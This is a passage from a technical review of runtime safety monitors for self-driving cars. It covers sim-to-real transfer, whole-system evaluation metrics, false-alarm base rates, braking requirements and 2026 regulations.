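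Lambertenghi and colleagues then gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles. It completed all eight real runs at the turn, compared with four of eight when it used its own perception. The average difference between its simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 meters to 0.25 meters. This test is the physical counterpart of experiments that give a driving system the simulator's state, and its results indicate that these failures came from perception. The system's own position came from the tracking cameras throughout, so the test didn't include localization errors.

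The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same left-turn commands, its turning radius was 0.81 meters smaller than the real car's 1.79 meters. But in normal driving the controller keeps correcting the car's path, which probably explains why such a large error did so little harm once the system had the obstacles' positions. Planning results therefore transferred better than perception results on this car. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems with full-size vehicles and better simulators, though not necessarily of the same size.

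### Why camera perception transfers worst

A depth sensor mainly measures the shape of the scene, which the researchers can copy from a floor plan. A camera image also depends on lighting, shadows, reflections, surface materials and the lens. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' obstacle tests, the simulated depth readings were off by about 11 centimeters on average. The simulated camera images had a structural similarity of only 0.21 to the real ones, where 1 means identical.

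Mixed-reality images scored 0.93, but most of each image was already real. The camera system's failures in mixed reality matched those on the real course, which is more useful evidence. DAVE-2 had learned from real images, so the fully simulated ones were unfamiliar to it, which may explain its false failures at the turn. An anomaly detector that learns what is normal from a simulator can have the reverse problem, because every real image may look anomalous to it.

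Practitioners at driving companies report similar difficulties. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees judged a simulator by the purpose of the test, so one adequate for planning or control could still be unsuitable for perception. They said that lighting, shadows and sensor behavior were costly or difficult to reproduce, and that perception errors can spread to planning and control.

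One interviewee added that a network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for a vehicle's computer. A monitor may need the same conversion, so engineers should test its accuracy and speed again afterward. Another interviewee described occasional serious failures that were hard to reproduce, which would make it difficult to record enough of them to score a monitor on the road. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

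### Moving a failure predictor onto a car

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that researchers have assessed many leading monitors only in simulators. Ayerdi and colleagues tested MarMot both in simulation and on their rover, but they used different circuits and disturbances in each, so the results don't measure how much performance the monitor lost on the rover.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) ran the same three driving networks in simulation and on a physical model car. The distribution of steering angles matched between the two, but the distribution of the car's distance from the center of the lane did not. The networks' uncertainty, which some monitors use as an anomaly score, was generally higher on the physical car, with an increase that ranged from negligible to large depending on the network.

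Even a moderate increase in anomaly scores can make an alarm threshold set in simulation unreliable on the road. Suppose that scores in normal simulated driving follow a bell curve, and that engineers set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation on the real car, the false-positive rate rises to about 13%. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed. A team could fix this by resetting the threshold using normal drives in the real car, without needing crash data. If the scores of safe and dangerous moments also overlap more on the road, a new threshold won't restore the lost accuracy.

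Mixed reality could supply the missing comparison of failure predictors. The simulator could still use the exact position of each virtual pedestrian to produce labels, while the monitor received mostly real images from a moving car. Hidden pedestrians would need extra work. Lambertenghi and colleagues' software keeps the nearer of the real and virtual depth readings, so a real van can hide a virtual person from the depth sensor. But it draws virtual objects on top of the camera image, so the same person would appear in front of the van unless the simulator also contained a matching van.

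## Whether such a detector can serve as a safety monitor

A detector could perform as well on the road as in simulation and still be a poor safety monitor. Recall and AUROC measure how well it detects anomalies, but the vehicle's safety depends on how the car responds to its alarms. A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the car to act on, and responding to a false alarm can cause a crash.

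### Danger removed, danger left and driving lost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for the whole system. They compare the same drive with no monitor, with the monitor, and with perfect perception. Each version gets a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*, which measures useful progress. Averaged over all test cases,

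safety gain = *S*(monitor) − *S*(no monitor),

residual hazard = *S*(perfect perception) − *S*(monitor),

availability cost = *M*(no monitor) − *M*(monitor).

The first two always add up to the total danger from perception errors in the unmonitored system. Researchers still have to choose how to compute *S* and *M*, and that choice can change the conclusion about a monitor.

The simplest way to evaluate a monitor is to score each camera frame separately. A frame loses its safety point if perception made an error and the monitor raised no alarm, and it loses its mission point if the monitor raised a false alarm. Safety gain is then recall multiplied by the share of frames with errors, so it adds little to the usual scores. The alternative is to let the alarms control the car and count the collisions.

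Guérin and colleagues tested a safety monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian walked out from between parked cars, and the car braked if its object detector, YOLOv5, found a pedestrian in a zone ahead. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast fell too low or if detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

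| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught 76% of the frames with errors and raised false alarms on about 9% of the others. By the second, it prevented half of the accidents and reduced the car's driving time by 80%.

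The loss of driving is so large because any alarm ended the drive. A false alarm on frame 20 counts as one mistake in the first row but loses 200 frames of driving in the second. A real car could continue after a short stop, so 80% probably overstates the loss. The measured safety gain is probably too high as well, because the simulated car stopped within one frame. That gain is also based on very few cases, since only about eight of the 53 runs had an accident without the monitor.

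In another of their tests, false alarms reduced safety directly. A drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing place, and a monitor could reject places that looked unsafe. If it rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on individual landing places, but only 0.108 when scored on where the drone would finally land, partly because rejecting a good place sometimes left only worse ones.

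### Which perception errors are hazardous

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same three measures on recorded images from BDD100k, a public driving dataset. Their monitor uses fuzzy logic, in which a case can belong partly to a category. Its inputs are the weather, the type of street, the time of day and image properties such as brightness and blur. From these it learned ten groups of conditions, each with a readable rule that predicts whether a YOLOv5 detector will miss something.

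The rules marked two groups as unreliable, and the researchers excluded those conditions from the car's permitted operation. They then tested the monitor on the remaining 87% of the validation images, about 2,300. They used two labels, one for any missed object and one for only hazardous misses, meaning a missed car in a zone directly ahead.

| Monitor | Gain, all misses | Cost, all misses | Gain, hazardous misses | Residual, hazardous misses | Cost, hazardous misses |
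|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.202 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy logic | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The detector missed something in about 41% of the images, but only about 0.5% had a hazardous miss. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses and raised needless alarms on about 3% of images. The neural network caught most of them, but only by raising an alarm on more than three-quarters of all images.

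Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the other monitors, but their results for hazardous misses don't support this. They argue that little danger remained once they had excluded the worst conditions. That is true, but the monitor removed none of it. The test was also too small to be conclusive, with about 11 hazardous images. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 3% of images would have about a 70% chance of missing all 11.

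Small differences in the table also mean little because gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but for hazardous misses the total varies from 0.0038 to 0.0057.

Hazardous misses are hard for the fuzzy monitor to catch because its inputs, such as weather, light and contrast, can be the same whether or not the detector has just missed a car in the lane ahead.

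### False alarms per hazard

Hazards are much rarer on real roads than in most tests. Suppose a monitor makes one decision per second and meets one true hazard, lasting one second, in every 100 hours of driving. Suppose also that its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. In 100 hours it makes 360,000 decisions and raises about 3,600 false alarms, one every 100 seconds. With base rate π, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are correct is

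precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 3,600) ≈ 0.025%.

This would be an excellent detector by research standards. If its scores for safe and hazardous moments followed bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.995. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.00025% at the same recall for half of its alarms to be correct. The thresholds for EvoEye's monitor were set to target false-positive rates of 5% and 1%.

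One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the monitor would respond needlessly about once every 280 hours. If misses were also independent, it would respond to 73% of hazards that lasted three seconds.

But errors in neighboring frames usually have the same cause. A reflection that sets off a false alarm is likely to still be there a second later. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of continuing for another second. The 3,600 false alarms then form about 720 episodes averaging five seconds, and about 460 of them last at least three. The car would still respond needlessly about once every 13 minutes. Confirmation removes brief errors such as sensor noise, but it can't prevent many of the false alarms caused by a wet road or an oddly shaped trailer that stays in view.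 EvoEye's monitor gained only modestly from a three-frame rule, which also made it miss more collisions.

Confirmation also takes time. At one decision per second, waiting for a third alarm adds two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 27 meters. Ten decisions per second would cut the wait to 0.2 seconds, but frames that close together are even more alike, so the rule would remove fewer false alarms.

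Misses also persist from frame to frame. Salvi and colleagues use an example in which the tracking software loses a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more lead to a crash. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, 14 misses in a row would almost never happen, but a detector that misses the car because of its unusual shape may keep missing it.

Their safety calculation treats every missed frame as a crash. The resulting rate of 0.00051 crashes per frame would mean about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames per second. The true rate must be far lower, but estimating it requires data on how misses cluster over time, which separate still images can't provide.

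### Alarms that come too late

Ferreira and colleagues show how to turn a safety goal into a requirement for a monitor. For an industrial robot that must not hit anyone, the monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. A vehicle with speed *v*, braking rate *b* and a delay τ before the brakes take effect needs

stopping distance = *v*τ + *v*² / 2*b*.

For a stationary obstacle, the shortest useful warning is the stopping distance divided by the speed *v*, which is τ + *v*/(2*b*). The table assumes a delay τ of half a second. Hard braking is 7.72 m/s², the rate in the *CarlaNCAP* test. Gentle braking is 4 m/s². The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, makes this the most that a vehicle should aim for in a fallback stop but allows harder braking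 after a severe failure.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Shortest useful warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | Hard | 18 m | 1.4 s |
| 30 mph | Gentle | 29 m | 2.2 s |
| 60 mph | Hard | 60 m | 2.2 s |
| 60 mph | Gentle | 103 m | 3.9 s |

At 60 mph, an alarm two seconds before impact would count as correct under a three-second label, but even hard braking couldn't prevent the crash by then. The alarm may still reduce the harm. At 30 mph, an alarm one second before impact would leave time to slow to about 20 mph, a benefit researchers would miss if they counted only avoided collisions.

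### When a needless stop is dangerous

Braking hard when there is no hazard puts the people behind at risk. Suppose a car is following one second behind at 30 mph, a gap of 13.4 meters, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the following car travels 20 meters before it starts to slow, and it hits the car in front. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead and the following car brakes hard, the following car stops with about four meters to spare.

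Gentle braking is therefore the better response to an alarm that is probably false, but it requires an earlier warning. Earlier warnings are harder to get right because more of the situations that look dangerous three seconds ahead turn out to be harmless.

The EU regulation tests for needless braking. A vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. An anomaly detector connected directly to the emergency brake could easily fail this test, because a branch on the road is unusual but most branches are harmless.

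A monitor can avoid some of this by matching its response to its confidence. A first alarm might slow the car from 30 to 25 mph, which would shorten a later hard stop from 18 meters to 14 with little risk to the car behind. Stronger evidence could trigger harder braking. Even so, slowing down every 100 seconds would annoy passengers and the drivers behind.

### Shared blind spots

A monitor is most valuable when the driving system has made a mistake, but its overall recall can be a poor guide to its performance in those cases. Suppose the driving system overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000, and a monitor has 90% recall over all pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss one pedestrian in 10,000. But if the monitor misses 80% of the pedestrians that the driving system overlooks, both will miss eight in 10,000. The monitor's overall recall could still be 90%, because the overlooked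 pedestrians are only 0.1% of the total.

A monitor and the system it checks can most easily miss the same hazard when they use the same sensor. In Guérin and colleagues' pedestrian test, the monitor and the object detector used the same camera images. The monitor's contrast check could respond to smoke, but if YOLOv5 missed a pedestrian in a clear image, the contrast would be normal and the consistency check would have no detection to examine. RiskMonitor, when used with the planner UniAD, similarly caught few of the collisions with objects that UniAD had missed.

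A second type of sensor can help if it doesn't fail on the same objects. If no sensor detects any sign of a person, as with the pedestrian behind the parked van, the remaining protection is to drive slowly enough to stop when someone appears.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate AI-based layer in the car checks every path proposed by the driving software against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path risks a collision. The cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, partly for redundancy.

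This layer checks plans, unlike a monitor that scores how unfamiliar images are. The company's description gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate and doesn't specify whether the layer detects road users independently. If the layer relies on the main software's list of road users, a path through an undetected pedestrian could pass every check.

Waymo also has an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving in road and simulation data. Its findings can improve later versions of the software, but that is different from stopping a car in time to prevent a crash.

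### What the rules require in late 2026

Regulators require driverless cars to monitor themselves but leave much of the method to the manufacturer. Under the 2022 text of the EU regulation, a vehicle must diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still perform the whole driving task. It must also detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, including limits on rain, fog and light, and stop safely if it reaches those limits. Reconstruction detectors could help detect when these limits are near, since they did best in fog and rain.

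The regulation also requires vehicles to anticipate danger from pedestrians hidden from view. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking account of accident data and how well careful human drivers perform. Each fallback stop must be recorded with its reason, which could let investigators count needless stops. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026.

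The 2022 text requires evidence that simulation tools are accurate and suitable for the system under test. The approval authority examines that evidence, and its findings limit what the simulator can be used to prove.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of one of them, UN Regulation No. 185, on July 30, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object. The other is a global technical regulation, which each country has to bring into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the draft includes a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring after deployment.

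According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, an official who helped lead the drafting said both texts depend more on the safety case and on reports from vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. An amendment proposed in June, which the site summarizes in *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. UN working groups are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. They have not yet decided how to rate a simulator's credibility or what safety margins to add, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

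China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027. If a human on standby fails to take over when needed, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself.

Voluntary standards cover more of the engineering. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise without a broken part, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 (first published in 2020) covers the safety case for autonomous vehicles. None of the three sets a recall or false-positive rate that every monitor must meet, so a manufacturer has to justify its own figures for its vehicle.

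### An imperfect monitor as one layer

A monitor that misses many hazards can still make a car safer, for example if it prevents a fifth of the crashes that the driving system would otherwise have and its false alarms do almost no harm. Many safety systems similarly rely on several imperfect layers that fail in different circumstances.

Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on the fallback response. The monitor in the example above raises 4,000 false alarms for each hazard it catches, so it reduces total harm only if a needless response does, on average, less than 1/4,000 of the harm that a correct one prevents. A slight slowdown might meet that condition, but an emergency stop in dense traffic might not.

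Even that comparison assumes that every hazard would have led to harm without the monitor. If the driving system already handles 99 of every 100 hazards, the monitor can help with only one of them, and the ratio rises to 400,000 false alarms for each useful alarm. As the driving system improves, its monitor must therefore make fewer needless interventions to be worth using.

A simulator score can't establish whether a detector can serve as a safety monitor, because it leaves out how often hazards occur on real roads and how other drivers react when the car brakes. Manufacturers can measure false alarms on the road by recording the monitor's alarms without connecting them to the brakes. If it raised no false alarms in 300 hours of representative driving, they could be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate was below one per 100 hours.

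Measuring recall on the road takes far longer. At one hazard per 100 hours, it would take 20,000 hours of driving to collect 200 hazards, enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within about four percentage points. If the driving system fails to handle only one hazard in 100, collecting 200 such hazards would take two million hours.

Simulation may therefore be the only practical way to estimate recall before deployment for the hazards that matter most. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator, and the model-car tests showed how far simulated failures can differ from real ones. Before relying on such an estimate, a manufacturer should reproduce some of the driving system's real failures in the simulator and check that the monitor responds to them as it does on the road.
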